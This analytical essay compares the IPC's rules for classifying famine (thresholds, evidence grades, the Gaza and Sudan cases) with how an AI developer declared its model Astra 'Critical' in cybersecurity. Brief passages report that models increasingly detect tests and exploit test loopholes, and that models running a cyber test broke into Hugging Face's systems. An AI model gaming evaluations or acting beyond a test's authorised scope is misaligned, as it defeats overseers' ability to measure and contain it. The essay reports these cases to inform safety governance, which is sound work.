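# Deciding when evidence is enough to declare a dangerous AI capability threshold crossed: lessons from famine classification

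## What declaring a threshold crossed means in famine and in AI

Hunger agencies and AI developers both define levels of danger in advance, then have to decide, usually on incomplete evidence, whether a place or a model has reached one. In a report of 22 August, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025), a panel of independent experts attached to the main international system for grading hunger, concluded "with reasonable evidence" that famine was under way in Gaza Governorate, the part of the Gaza Strip around Gaza City. The rules allow that grade when analysts lack clear data on one of three measures. A year later OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), designated its AI model Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections around the model.

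By the time the committee can confirm a famine, children are already wasting and people are dying, and the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC (2024), warns that action at that point comes late. A capability threshold, by contrast, concerns what a model could do. OpenAI's finding means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. That can be true before any attack has happened, and the purpose of establishing it is to act before one does.

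### The famine scale and the people who run it

The IPC grew out of a shortage of food aid in Somalia. *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It’s failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a Reuters investigation, recounts that relief groups there had too little food for everyone and no consistent way to identify the people closest to starvation. One man, angry about his clan's share, fired at aid workers. Nicholas Haan, an American on the UN aid effort, proposed that international experts and Somali leaders classify hunger together, using evidence, so that both would accept hard choices about where the food went.

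The Food Security Analysis Unit for Somalia (FSAU), a project of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, began using the scale in February 2004. Haan wrote the scale's first manual, FSAU's *Integrated Food Security and Humanitarian Phase Classification* (2006), which explains that agencies at the time described places as "vulnerable" or as a "hotspot" with no common measure. A place that one team called an emergency could be better off than a place to which another team gave a milder label. The label influenced what kind of help a place got, who paid for it and how far ahead anyone planned. Haan's scale tied each label to things that analysts could check, such as death rates and child malnutrition, so that donors could compare conditions across countries and years.

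The current scale has five phases. *What is the IPC?*, a guide from the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), describes each phase by what a household can still manage.

| Phase | Condition of a household |
|---|---|
| 1, minimal | Meets its food and other basic needs without unusual measures |
| 2, stressed | Eats just enough, but cannot pay for some other essentials |
| 3, crisis | Goes short of food, or avoids this only by using up what it needs to earn a living |
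| 4, emergency | Has large food gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or narrows the gaps only by desperate measures such as selling off its assets |
| 5, catastrophe or famine | Has an extreme lack of food even after trying everything else; starvation and destitution are evident |

Analysts call Phase 5 "catastrophe" when they classify a household and "famine" when they classify an area. An area normally enters a phase once at least 20 percent of its people are in that phase or a worse one, but for famine the IPC also requires extreme levels of child malnutrition and death across the area.

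An area can therefore have many starving households without being in famine, so a count of people "in Phase 5", or catastrophe, does not by itself mean there is a famine. In August 2025 analysts estimated that 25 percent of households in Deir al-Balah, a governorate south of Gaza City, were in catastrophe, but they classified the governorate as Phase 4, with child malnutrition still below the famine level. The Food Security Cluster (2025), which coordinates agencies working on food aid, reported more than half a million people in catastrophe across the Gaza Strip. Only about 280,000 of them lived in the area that the IPC found to be in famine, according to Dawn's *How global hunger monitor determines famine* (2025).

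Analysts also project the most likely phase over the coming weeks or months. The Gaza report projected famine in Deir al-Balah and neighbouring Khan Younis by the end of September 2025. A "risk of famine" statement describes a scenario that is worse than the projection but has a realistic chance of happening, and the IPC does not count it as a classification. These forecasts are closer than a famine finding to a judgement about an AI model because they concern harm that has not yet happened. But a projection is for a specific place and period, while a capability finding leaves open whether anyone will ever use the ability.

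In each country a technical working group, usually led by the national government, analyses the data and places areas on the scale. The IPC collects no data of its own, so the groups use data from the World Food Programme, other relief organisations and government agencies. The Famine Review Committee examines the evidence before the results are released if a working group finds a famine, if its members cannot agree whether there is one, or if the IPC's central office or a partner organisation has concerns. Haan sat on the committee that reviewed Gaza.

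According to the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), a second edition in 2012 turned the local scheme in Somalia into a global one, and the 2019 edition added fuller rules for famine and for places that aid workers can hardly reach. The manual lists 15 partner organisations, and the UN (2025) counted 21 by the time of the Gaza report. Senior officers from these organisations form the steering committee that oversees the system. Masri and colleagues found that the central operation had 60 paid staff and an annual budget of $8.5 million in 2024, while the IPC estimated that its analyses helped to direct $6 billion of aid a year.

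### Classification and declaration

Classification is the technical finding that an area meets the famine thresholds, and declaration is an authority's public announcement of that finding. The IPC classifies and leaves declaring to governments and international agencies. FEWS NET, which makes its own analyses on the same scale, has no power to declare a famine either (Michigan Public, *A declaration of famine is rare. It's now happened twice in 2025*, 2025). In the Gaza case, the UN relief chief, Tom Fletcher, made the announcement as the report appeared, telling reporters in Geneva, "It is a famine, the Gaza famine."

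CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine* counts Gaza as only the fifth famine classification since 2004, after Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. Neither classifying nor declaring a famine obliges anyone to send food. Dawn notes that a classification does not trigger a formal response, though it can concentrate attention. An aid official in WBHM's *Famine is declared in Gaza* said it "puts the world on notice."

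Separating the two steps lets analysts publish a finding without needing a minister's endorsement. It also lets officials leave a finding unannounced. OpenAI's procedure for Astra did not separate them. The company wrote the policy, judged the test results and announced the conclusion.

### If-then commitments in AI

The policy is a safety framework, in which a developer describes how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these promises remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy that sets precautions based on the risks a model presents.

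The core of such a framework is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. Before any of its models has the dangerous ability, the developer describes that ability and the protection it would require. It then tests each new model and compares the results with the description.

A model meets the "if" for OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity when it can do either of two things. It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The "then" requires safeguards that stop malicious users from using the model for such work, and that detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. Both requirements apply during development as well as before release.

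A commitment of this form lets people who disagree about whether or when dangerous models will arrive agree on what to do if one does, and it requires little of a developer until then. But a developer can release a dangerous model without breaking the commitment, as long as it never concludes that the condition has been met.

Capability tests and system cards recur as evidence in these decisions. A capability test is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do. Astra scored 100 percent on one such test, ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks from known flaws. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and threshold decisions. OpenAI released Astra's system card on 3 September, along with a shorter *Safety overview* (2026).

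### The four parts of a procedure

Any procedure for declaring a threshold crossed needs a threshold, a rule for incomplete evidence, someone who decides, and a consequence. The rule for incomplete evidence is easy to overlook. Without it, a government that keeps survey teams out, or a developer that runs only easy tests, can put off a finding for as long as it likes.

The IPC defines its famine threshold largely in numbers, while OpenAI describes its threshold in words and gives no figure for how many hardened systems make "many". When data are missing, the IPC permits a famine classification if two of its three measures have clearly passed their thresholds and analysts judge that the third probably has. OpenAI announced its uncertainty on 7 August, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. It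 concluded that the model had them after more than three weeks of further testing. Bengio and colleagues report a similar difficulty in 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Famine and AI declarations differ most in who makes them and what follows. Governments that dread the word "famine" usually lead the first analysis in their own country, but they have no seat on the outside committee that reviews it. Once that committee confirms a famine, nobody is obliged to act. OpenAI's framework does attach duties to a finding, but they fall on OpenAI, which also makes the finding. The Astra decision had no equivalent of the famine committee, so a "Critical" rating had to come from the company it would have burdened.

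### False alarms and missed declarations

The decision can be a false alarm, or it can come late or not at all. FSAU called these errors of commission and errors of omission. It said that exaggerating a crisis wastes resources and can undermine the livelihoods of the people aid is meant to help, while missing one can lead to deaths and lasting poverty. By this account the second error is plainly worse, which is a reason to act on less than complete proof, though it does not establish how much less.

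Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI policymakers, the "evidence dilemma," in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. For a developer, the harms of a false alarm include delay and lost usefulness. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If Astra had been below the threshold, the checks would have disrupted that work to guard against a danger that did not exist.

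When a declaration is missed, people use a dangerous model without the protections it requires. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

A model can also be dangerous before its release, so a developer that checks its thresholds only when a model is ready for customers may check too late. Before the Astra decision, OpenAI models running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reports that a model OpenAI had never released played a key part. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

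Hindsight will probably help less with AI than it does with famine. After a famine, researchers can estimate how many people died and when, and compare this with the date of the classification. If no serious attack follows the release of a model like Astra, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the safeguards worked or the model was never as dangerous as its tests suggested.

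## The three measurements that define a famine

An area is in famine when at least 20 percent of its households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of its young children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, and at least two in every 10,000 people die each day. These figures come from the reference table in the IPC's 2021 manual, which is still the current edition. If surveyors can only measure children's arms, the malnutrition threshold becomes 15 percent.

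The table also sets the figures for Phase 4, the level just below famine.

| Measure | Phase 4, emergency | Phase 5, famine |
|---|---|---|
| Households short of food | At least 20% with large gaps | At least 20% with an extreme lack |
| Young children acutely malnourished, by weight for height | 15 to 29.9%, or far above the usual level | 30% or more |
| Deaths per 10,000 people a day, all ages | 1 to 1.99, or more than twice the reference rate | 2 or more |
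| Deaths per 10,000 children under five a day | 2 to 3.99 | 4 or more |

### How surveyors take the measurements

Surveyors measure lack of food mostly by questioning households. For the Household Hunger Scale, they ask how often in the past month a household had no food at all, someone went to sleep hungry, or someone went a whole day and night without eating. The answers add up to a score from 0 to 6, and a 5 or 6 indicates Phase 5. Most of the other common questionnaires do not distinguish Phase 5 from Phase 4. For example, the Food Consumption Score, which is based on how often a household eats various kinds of food, is "poor" in both.

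Survey teams measure malnutrition by weighing children aged six months to just under five years and measuring their height. Under IPC (2020) guidance, a child counts as acutely malnourished if their weight is more than two standard deviations below the norm for their height. About 2 percent of healthy children fall that low. A child with oedema, a swelling caused by severe malnutrition, counts at any weight.

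The quicker test measures the upper arm with a tape, using a cut-off of 125 millimetres. The tape and the scales identify partly different children, so 15 percent by tape does not convert directly to 30 percent by scales. IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.0* (2019), the edition before the current one, told analysts who relied on arm measurements to consider how the two tests relate. It also called for at least two further indicators on the immediate causes of malnutrition.

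To measure the death rate, interviewers ask each household who lived there at the start of a set period and who has died since. The 2019 manual recommended a period of no more than 90 days, so that the rate describes recent conditions. It also instructed analysts to leave out deaths from injury, so the rate excludes people killed by bombs and bullets in a war.

The result is called the crude death rate because it covers all ages together. A World Food Programme official quoted in Global Issues' *What is famine?* (2024) gave the threshold as two deaths per 10,000 for adults and four for children. The figure of four is correct for children under five, but the figure of two applies to the whole population, including children.

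### Why a famine needs all three

Any one of the measurements can be high for reasons other than famine. Measles or dirty water can raise both malnutrition and deaths in a place with enough to eat, so the IPC accepts malnutrition and deaths as evidence of famine only where lack of food helps explain them.

Food questionnaires can mislead too. In the manual's example from Tete, Mozambique, 44 percent of households had a poor Food Consumption Score in 2016. That figure alone would have put the area in Phase 4 or 5. But the analysts knew that 13 percent of households scored poorly even after the harvest in a normal year, and that people there ate mostly cereals and vegetables in the lean season, which lowers the score. Fewer than 10 percent of households had turned to emergency measures to get food, and the analysts classified the area as Phase 3.

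Requiring all three conditions makes a false alarm less likely but delays the finding. People usually run short of food first, then become malnourished, and deaths rise last. An area can therefore meet the first two conditions for weeks while analysts wait for the third. Separate rules allow a finding when data on one measure are missing.

### Which area the numbers describe

The 2019 manual allowed a famine classification for any geographical area or group of households totaling at least 10,000 people. The units classified have varied widely. In 2024 the IPC found famine in a single camp, Zamzam in North Darfur. The 2017 famine in South Sudan covered parts of one state and nearly 80,000 people, and the 2011 famine in Somalia covered about 490,000.

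The choice of area to classify can decide the result. Suppose a camp of 20,000 people has a death rate of 3 per 10,000 people per day and lies in a district where the other 180,000 people have a rate of 0.8. About six people die each day in the camp and 14 outside it, so the rate for the whole district is about 1.0. Analysts who classify the whole district will find a death rate at the bottom of Phase 4, while those who classify the camp separately will find one well above the famine threshold.

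### How sharp a line a death rate of 2.0 can be

Suppose surveyors ask about 3,000 people over a 90-day period and learn of 54 deaths. The survey covers 270,000 person-days, or 27 blocks of 10,000, so the crude death rate is 54 divided by 27, or 2.0, which puts the area exactly at the threshold.

But a count of 54 is partly due to chance. If deaths occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, here about 7.3. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard deviations either way, from about 40 deaths to about 68. Dividing by 27 again gives a rate from 1.5 to 2.5.

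With one fewer death, the rate would have been 1.96, below the threshold of 2.0. If the true rate were either 1.8 or 2.2, more than one in five surveys of this size would put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

Real surveys are less precise than this. Interviewers usually visit clusters of neighbouring households, and neighbours share wells, infections and food shortages, so their deaths are not independent. If clustering doubles the variance, the interval widens to about 1.25 to 2.75. Families also misremember dates, and a household in which everyone has died has nobody left to interview. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for misremembered dates or missing households. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, 12,000 in this case, often in a place where surveyors are in danger.

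In a population of 500,000, a rate of 2.0 means 100 deaths a day, and the simple interval runs from 75 to 125. At a rate of 1.9, 95 people die each day and the area falls below the famine threshold. People planning food deliveries have no reason to treat those two places differently, and the survey is too imprecise to distinguish them. The threshold is useful for naming a level of disaster that people can compare across countries, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to start aid.

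The 2019 manual made some allowance for sampling error. Analysts could still count deaths as evidence of famine when the crude death rate was below 2, if its confidence interval reached 2 and the rate for children under five was above 4. With 46 deaths in the same survey, the crude rate would be 1.7 and the interval about 1.2 to 2.2, so the deaths would count if the under-five rate was above 4. Oddly, a smaller survey meets the interval condition more easily because its interval is wider.

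Replacing the words in AI thresholds with numbers would not solve this problem. A developer that put a figure on "many hardened systems" would still have to decide what to do about a model that scored just under that figure on one run and just over it on the next.

### Where the numbers came from

Officials in British India wrote the first well-known rules for recognising a famine, the Famine Codes, in the 1880s. The codes distinguished near-scarcity, scarcity and famine, and listed rising grain prices, unusual migration and crime as warning signs. Officials also opened "test works", which offered hard labour for very low pay, and took a large turnout as a sign that people were desperate. None of these signs required officials to measure a death rate, and the purpose was to start relief before large numbers of people died.

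The death-rate figures came later, from emergency medicine. By the 1990s, relief agencies in refugee camps commonly treated one death per 10,000 people a day, about double the normal rate in poor countries, as an emergency. They treated two deaths per 10,000 people a day as an emergency out of control.

In 2004 Paul Howe and Stephen Devereux proposed a famine scale that used both death rates and child malnutrition. Their "famine" level began at one death per 10,000 people a day and 20 percent malnutrition, and "severe famine" at five deaths and 40 percent. An area with a death rate of 1.5 and 25 percent malnutrition would be in famine on their scale but in Phase 4 on the IPC's. So the IPC's figures are a convention, and its threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day doesn't mark any particular change in a population.

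FAO's *IPC Manual Version 1.1*, the 2008 revision of Haan's original, traces the system to international humanitarian guidelines, earlier classification schemes and analysis of food security in Somalia.

No country or region may revise the reference table, so a government cannot change the famine thresholds during its own crisis. The partner organisations can revise the table through their Technical Advisory Group, taking account of users' experience and new research. In 2021 they added another hunger questionnaire and kept the famine thresholds from 2019.

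The partners can also introduce changes in stages. IPC's *Protocolos para la clasificación de crisis alimentarias y nutricionales prolongadas* sets out their new rules for long-running food crises, with a plan to use the rules for a first phase, review them in early 2026 and then possibly revise them.

### Whether one death rate suits every country

The Gaza famine led some researchers to question the IPC's death-rate thresholds. *Rethinking current famine classification*, a 2026 comment in The Lancet by De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, argues that the thresholds were made for rural Africa and fail in richer, urban populations. Before October 2023, fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day in Gaza. Deaths from causes other than injury would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the famine threshold of 2 per 10,000 per day. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a sixfold or sevenfold rise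 would be enough.

A population can therefore starve for a long time without meeting the definition of famine. From December 2023 to October 2025, about 95 percent of Gaza's people were in Phase 3 or worse, a larger share than in any other crisis since the IPC began. The Famine Review Committee did not confirm a famine until August 2025, and de Zwarte and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of reliable data on deaths.

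They find the same problem in the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, when food ran out in the occupied western Netherlands. By March 1945, about 3.4 in every 10,000 infants were dying each day in the major cities, four times the rate before the war. The rate among children aged one to four had risen sevenfold, but only to 0.5. If there were about as many children at each year of age, the combined rate for under-fives would be about 1.1, which is in the IPC's range for Phase 3 and below its famine threshold of 4.

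The threshold for young children can also miss deaths among older children. In the Soviet Union in 1922, Greece in the early 1940s and Darfur in the mid-1980s, death rates rose by the largest proportion among children aged five to 14.

Their remaining objections concern timing and politics. Dutch rations fell below subsistence three months before deaths began to rise. Babies whose mothers went hungry in the last third of pregnancy weighed 300 grams less at birth than babies born before the famine, but IPC classifications don't use birth weight. They add that a definition that depends on death data rewards authorities for preventing its collection.

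The argument about baselines is hard to rebut on its own terms, and the reference table partly reflects it. For Phase 4, a death rate more than twice the reference rate is enough, whatever the absolute figure. Phase 5 has no such alternative. A population that starts at 0.1 deaths per 10,000 people per day can meet the Phase 4 death criterion at just over 0.2, and its death rate can then rise almost tenfold before it meets the criterion for famine. For a population that starts at 0.3, the rise between the two criteria is only about threefold.

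There is still a good case for one absolute standard, because donors use the scale to compare places. If the IPC called any sixfold rise in deaths a famine, the threshold in a population of 500,000 would be about 30 deaths a day at Gaza's baseline, but about 90 where the baseline was 0.3 deaths per 10,000 people a day. A donor with food for only one of these places could not tell from the shared label that three times as many people were dying in the second.

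A relative rule would also require the highest death rates in populations that have been in crisis longest. Years of war raise the normal death rate, so a population that starts at 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day would have to reach 3.0 before a sixfold rule applied. Analysts would need to agree on which year was normal, often for places with no reliable death records, and a government that wanted to avoid a famine classification could dispute the baseline as well as the survey.

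*The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026) points out that most IPC analyses take place outside famines and guide a good deal of aid, so changing how the scale treats deaths could affect comparisons far beyond Gaza.

The better remedy is probably to keep the absolute death-rate threshold for famine and publish the rise over the normal death rate beside it. Collecting data on birth weights, as de Zwarte and colleagues recommend, would give an earlier warning without redefining famine. They also question whether classification should rest on deaths at all. Dropping the death criterion could allow earlier action, but it would require another way to separate famine from the much more common emergencies in Phase 4.

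They also write that the IPC "retracted" the Gaza declaration in December 2025, which could suggest that the August finding was a mistake. In December, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) described a cycle in which restrictions on supplies drive malnutrition up, the IPC issues an alert or analysis, and more supplies usually follow. Malnutrition then moves slightly away from the famine thresholds, but after a few months supplies shrink and it rises again. An area in that cycle can go in and out of famine while its people remain badly hungry.

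### Above one threshold in South Darfur

Sudan had the opposite case in October 2026, with malnutrition above the famine threshold but no famine classification. On 12 October the IPC issued an alert about the Darfur and Kordofan regions, where drought had followed years of war. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that surveys of children in two camps for displaced people in Eastern Jebel Marra, South Darfur, found 38 percent acutely malnourished in one camp and 30.8 percent in the other.

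Only the first figure is far from 30 percent. For the second, sampling error alone would give a range of about 27 to 34.5 percent if surveyors had measured a simple random sample of 600 children.

Malnutrition is only one of the three conditions. Hunger in the camps was severe and death rates were high, but child deaths may have been below the famine line. The International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* describes them as reaching "emergency levels". If that refers to the IPC's table, it means between two and four deaths per 10,000 children a day. The Famine Review Committee said it had too little survey data for a full analysis, though the evidence pointed to a rapidly worsening situation.

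Other figures from the area do not fill the gap. allAfrica's *Sudan: Malnutrition Deaths Reach 1,852* (2026) reports that the civil authority in territory held by a faction of the Sudan Liberation Movement, a rebel group, counted 1,852 deaths linked to acute malnutrition. To turn that count into a death rate, analysts need to know how many people and days it covers. Over 90 days, 1,852 deaths would be a rate of about 2.1 among 100,000 people, just above the famine threshold, but only about 0.2 among a million.

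The IPC had issued a similar alert in February, when 52.9 percent of young children in Um Baru and 34 percent in Kernoi, both in North Darfur, were acutely malnourished. TimesLIVE's *Malnutrition reaches famine levels in two more areas of Sudan’s North Darfur* (2026) noted that such an alert is not a formal famine classification. Neither place was among the 20 areas the IPC had listed as at risk of famine the previous autumn.

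## Classifying a famine when data are missing

Gaps like those in South Darfur are normal where famine is most likely, because the fighting that cuts off food also keeps survey teams out. If the IPC waited for three good surveys, it would rarely find a famine in a war. Its rules let analysts use weaker evidence if they score it openly and give the finding a lower grade.

### How analysts score evidence

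Analysts score each source's reliability by how sound its method was and how closely its data match the period under study. Under the IPC's 2021 manual, a recent survey with a good method and a representative sample scores R2, the highest mark. A source with a weaker method or older data scores R1, with a plus or minus for finer distinctions. R0 is for quick, improvised assessments in places that aid workers can hardly enter.

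Analysts also distinguish direct evidence, which measures hunger, malnutrition or deaths, from indirect evidence such as food prices, disease outbreaks and aid deliveries. A full famine classification requires R2 direct evidence on all three measures, plus four other pieces of evidence that score at least R1. The malnutrition figure must come from weighing and measuring children or checking them for oedema, and the death rate from a representative survey. Analysts may infer the level of hunger if they have good data on malnutrition and deaths.

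Few places in famine can supply all this, so in 2019 the IPC added a lower grade called "Famine Likely". It requires R1 evidence on at least two of the three measures, again with four supporting pieces. Arm measurements, hospital records and death registers all count towards it. The grade allows more doubt about conditions, but every figure, whether measured or inferred, must still reach the famine threshold.

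The partners revised these rules in 2021. The IPC's 2019 manual had let analysts use arm measurements for a full famine classification, but the current one accepts them only for the lower grade. The 2021 edition also lets working groups that can't meet even the lower standard consult the Famine Review Committee as a last resort. The committee may reach a "Famine Likely" finding based on the whole body of evidence and its own expert judgement.

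The committee had already used its judgement in this way. *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* (Santana, 2025) quotes the committee's admission that the 2017 famine finding in South Sudan was "not in full accordance with the minimal evidence requirements".

### Where surveyors can hardly go

Special rules apply where aid workers have little or no access. A team may have only a few hours on the ground to measure children's arms, ask whether families have gone whole days without eating, count graves and read clinic records. Analysts can also examine people who have just fled a closed area, as long as they allow for the length of the journey, since a child may have lost weight on the way.

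Results from one camp or village apply only to that place and others like it, and a team needs at least three sites to describe a whole district. The data should be no more than three to five months old. Analysts may not publish a table of how many people are in each phase. A famine classification needs R0 evidence on all three measures, rather than the two required for an ordinary classification.

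A remote camp can receive a full famine classification on evidence that would be too weak for a town with open roads. This is inconsistent, but if the same standard applied everywhere, whoever closed the roads could also prevent the classification. The evidence must still come from someone who has reached the camp or met people who have left it. If the evidence falls below the minimum, analysts colour the area grey on the map, for "inadequate evidence".

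### Inferring a number that nobody has measured

The manual describes three ways to estimate how many households have an extreme lack of food when no survey exists. The first is calibration, in which analysts work out what level of a local sign of hunger corresponds to Phase 5 when that sign has no global cut-off, such as families eating a wild plant they normally avoid. The second is to extrapolate from a similar place or an earlier date. The third is to reason from causes. For example, if the harvest failed, the market closed and no aid arrived, most families have probably run out of food. Analysts must use at least two of these methods and at least four pieces of evidence.

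For malnutrition and deaths, most of the listed substitutes are other measurements. Analysts may use a survey of a similar area from the same season, a survey from the past six months, or figures from the same season in at least two comparable years out of the last five.

Reasoning from causes can become circular. If analysts infer malnutrition from lack of food, and deaths from malnutrition, the evidence for all three conditions rests on a single observation. Requiring separate evidence on at least two measures reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

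### The grades of finding

The IPC's fact sheet of October 2024 defines two grades of current famine and distinguishes both from statements about the future.

| Finding | What analysts conclude |
|---|---|
| Famine with solid evidence | Clear and compelling evidence shows famine conditions on all three measures |
| Famine with reasonable evidence | Clear evidence shows that two thresholds have been reached, and the third probably has been |
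| Projected famine | The area will probably pass the thresholds in a stated future period |
| Risk of famine | The area could pass them in a worst case that has a realistic chance of happening |

A projection can cover an area that is still below the thresholds, but its evidence must be no more than 12 months old when the projection period ends. A risk statement does not include an estimate of how many people face the risk.

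The IPC renamed "Famine Likely" to "Famine with reasonable evidence" in 2022. The 2021 manual uses the old name, as does FEWS NET's June 2024 explainer, *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)*.

The wording also became firmer. Under the manual, analysts who reported "Famine Likely" had to add that the evidence was "not enough to confirm or deny the condition". In the fact sheet, the same grade counts as a famine classification. In 2020 the committee found "Famine Likely" in Pibor county, South Sudan, and the IPC now lists Pibor among its confirmed famines.

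The World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines*, a table of the committee's cases, lists the grade for both Pibor and the 2024 famine in Darfur as "reasonable evidence". FDD's *Israel Rebukes Gaza Famine Designation by Multi-Agency Global Body* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, correctly stressed that the evidence on Gaza was "reasonable" and not "solid", but the same was true of the two famines before it.

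### Gaza before August 2025

The committee reviewed Gaza five times from December 2023 and found famine only in the fifth review. The World Peace Foundation lists the 2023 and 2024 findings. The last figure below comes from SBS News' *UN-backed global hunger monitor confirms famine in Gaza City*.

| Date | Finding | People in Phase 5 across the Strip |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Risk of famine in the whole Strip | 378,000 |
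| March 2024 | Famine projected in the north | 677,000 |
| May 2024 | No determination for the north | No new figure |
| June 2024 | Risk of famine in the whole Strip | 343,000 |
| August 2025 | Famine in Gaza Governorate | 514,000 |

The May 2024 review examined a separate analysis by FEWS NET, which had judged that the north had probably passed the famine thresholds. The committee did not find this plausible, citing "uncertainty and lack of convergence of the supporting evidence". The IPC uses "convergence" to mean that different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. The committee could not tell whether the north had passed the thresholds, so it did not rule out famine. When the IPC's own data for May arrived in June, the finding changed to a risk of famine.

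When the committee can't decide, the area gets no famine classification. OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, strengthening the model's protections while the company still could not rule out critical abilities.

An IPC alert on 29 July 2025 stated that Gaza had passed two of the three thresholds, for food consumption and for malnutrition. The third is for deaths, and Santana explains that nobody had a robust measurement of them. A team from several agencies began a full analysis the next day. The team could not reach a conclusion on deaths in Gaza Governorate and left that question to the committee.

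### The evidence for the August classification

The data on food were the strongest part of the case. Interviewers telephoned households chosen at random from a list covering about 80 percent of those in the Strip, and 1,004 completed the survey in July. In Gaza Governorate, 36 percent of 504 households reported the most severe level of hunger, above the threshold of 20 percent. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 32 to 40 percent.

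A telephone survey can miss the poorest people. The IPC Famine Review Committee discounted this risk because nearly every household had a mobile phone before the war, but that doesn't show who could keep one charged in July 2025. The committee also asked survey teams to check their Arabic translations of the hunger questions and to find out why two standard questionnaires gave different results. The errors from these weaknesses would have to be very large to bring the survey's figure of 36 percent below the 20 percent threshold.

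In neighboring North Gaza, interviewers reached only 94 households, and 28 percent reported the most severe hunger. With so few interviews, the range is about 19 to 37 percent, which extends just below the threshold. The analysts also had too little evidence to classify malnutrition there. The committee judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but it recommended leaving the area unclassified. FEWS NET (2025) added that famine was possibly under way there too. An area can therefore be left unclassified on an IPC map because conditions were too bad for anyone to measure.

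The malnutrition data were weaker than the food data. No one had been able to survey a representative sample of children, so the committee relied on arm measurements that relief workers took at feeding programmes, vaccination sessions and clinics. The committee thought these measurements were more likely to understate malnutrition than to overstate it, because many of the children had been receiving extra food. But children at clinics are more likely to be sick than children in a random sample, which would make malnutrition look more common than it was.

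By the end of July, more than 15 percent of the children screened in Gaza Governorate had an arm circumference below the cut-off for malnutrition, and the proportion was doubling about every four weeks. To estimate the equivalent rate by weight for height, the committee used earlier surveys from the Middle East, in which weight for height identified about 1.9 times as many malnourished children as arm circumference did. At that ratio, 15 percent by arm circumference corresponds to 28.5 percent by weight for height, slightly below the usual famine threshold of 30 percent, and 16 percent corresponds to just over 30 percent.

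The committee looked for supporting evidence in measurements of pregnant and breastfeeding women. In its experience, when around 40 percent of these women are malnourished, malnutrition in children has usually reached famine levels. But in Deir al-Balah more than 40 percent of the women were already malnourished, compared with 9 percent of the children. The committee attributed this to parents going without food so that their children could eat. If so, the women's figures are evidence of severe hunger but a poor guide to how many children were malnourished.

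The committee also fitted curves to three months of screening data and projected them to the end of September. The projections showed more than half the children in Gaza Governorate malnourished by then, along with 25 percent in Deir al-Balah and 19 percent in Khan Younis. Malnutrition can't keep rising this way for long, and a change in food supplies would alter the trend. The committee acknowledged that better access might keep the projected areas below the thresholds.

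### How the committee inferred the death rate

The committee had no survey of deaths for the six weeks in question. An earlier household study had found a death rate of about 1 per 10,000 people per day, but it covered October 2023 to January 2025 and included people killed in the fighting. The Gaza health ministry had counted 240 deaths from malnutrition or starvation by 15 August, including 107 children, with an average of six deaths a day over the last five days.

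Those six deaths a day are far below the famine threshold. SBS News reports that about 280,000 people in Gaza Governorate were in catastrophe, which the IPC put at 30 percent of the population there, so the governorate had roughly 930,000 people. For a population of that size, the threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people per day is about 190 deaths a day. Even if all six recorded deaths had happened in Gaza Governorate, the true number would have had to be about 30 times as high to reach the threshold.

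The ministry's figure counts deaths it officially attributed to hunger, while the IPC's rate also includes people who die of disease because hunger has weakened them. In a famine, infections such as measles often kill more people than starvation alone. Many of the sick could not reach a hospital, and only half of Gaza's hospitals were even partly working. The committee wrote that "the absence of data should not be interpreted as an absence of mortality".

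It then inferred that deaths in Gaza Governorate had already passed the threshold, because malnutrition was rising exponentially, clean water and medical care had collapsed, and these conditions had led to very high death rates in past famines. It judged that deaths in Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, where fewer children were malnourished, had not passed it.

The committee published no estimate of the death rate in any of the three areas. It inferred the death rate largely from malnutrition, so the classification depended on two measurements and an argument linking them to the death rate. The reasonable-evidence grade allows this, but the committee overstated its conclusion when it wrote that the thresholds "have already been exceeded".

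The committee also noted that 1,859 of the 10,201 violent deaths the ministry had reported since March were of people trying to get food or aid. It described these deaths as linked to food insecurity, but they do not count toward the death rate used to classify famine, because the IPC excludes deaths from injury.

### Israel's objections

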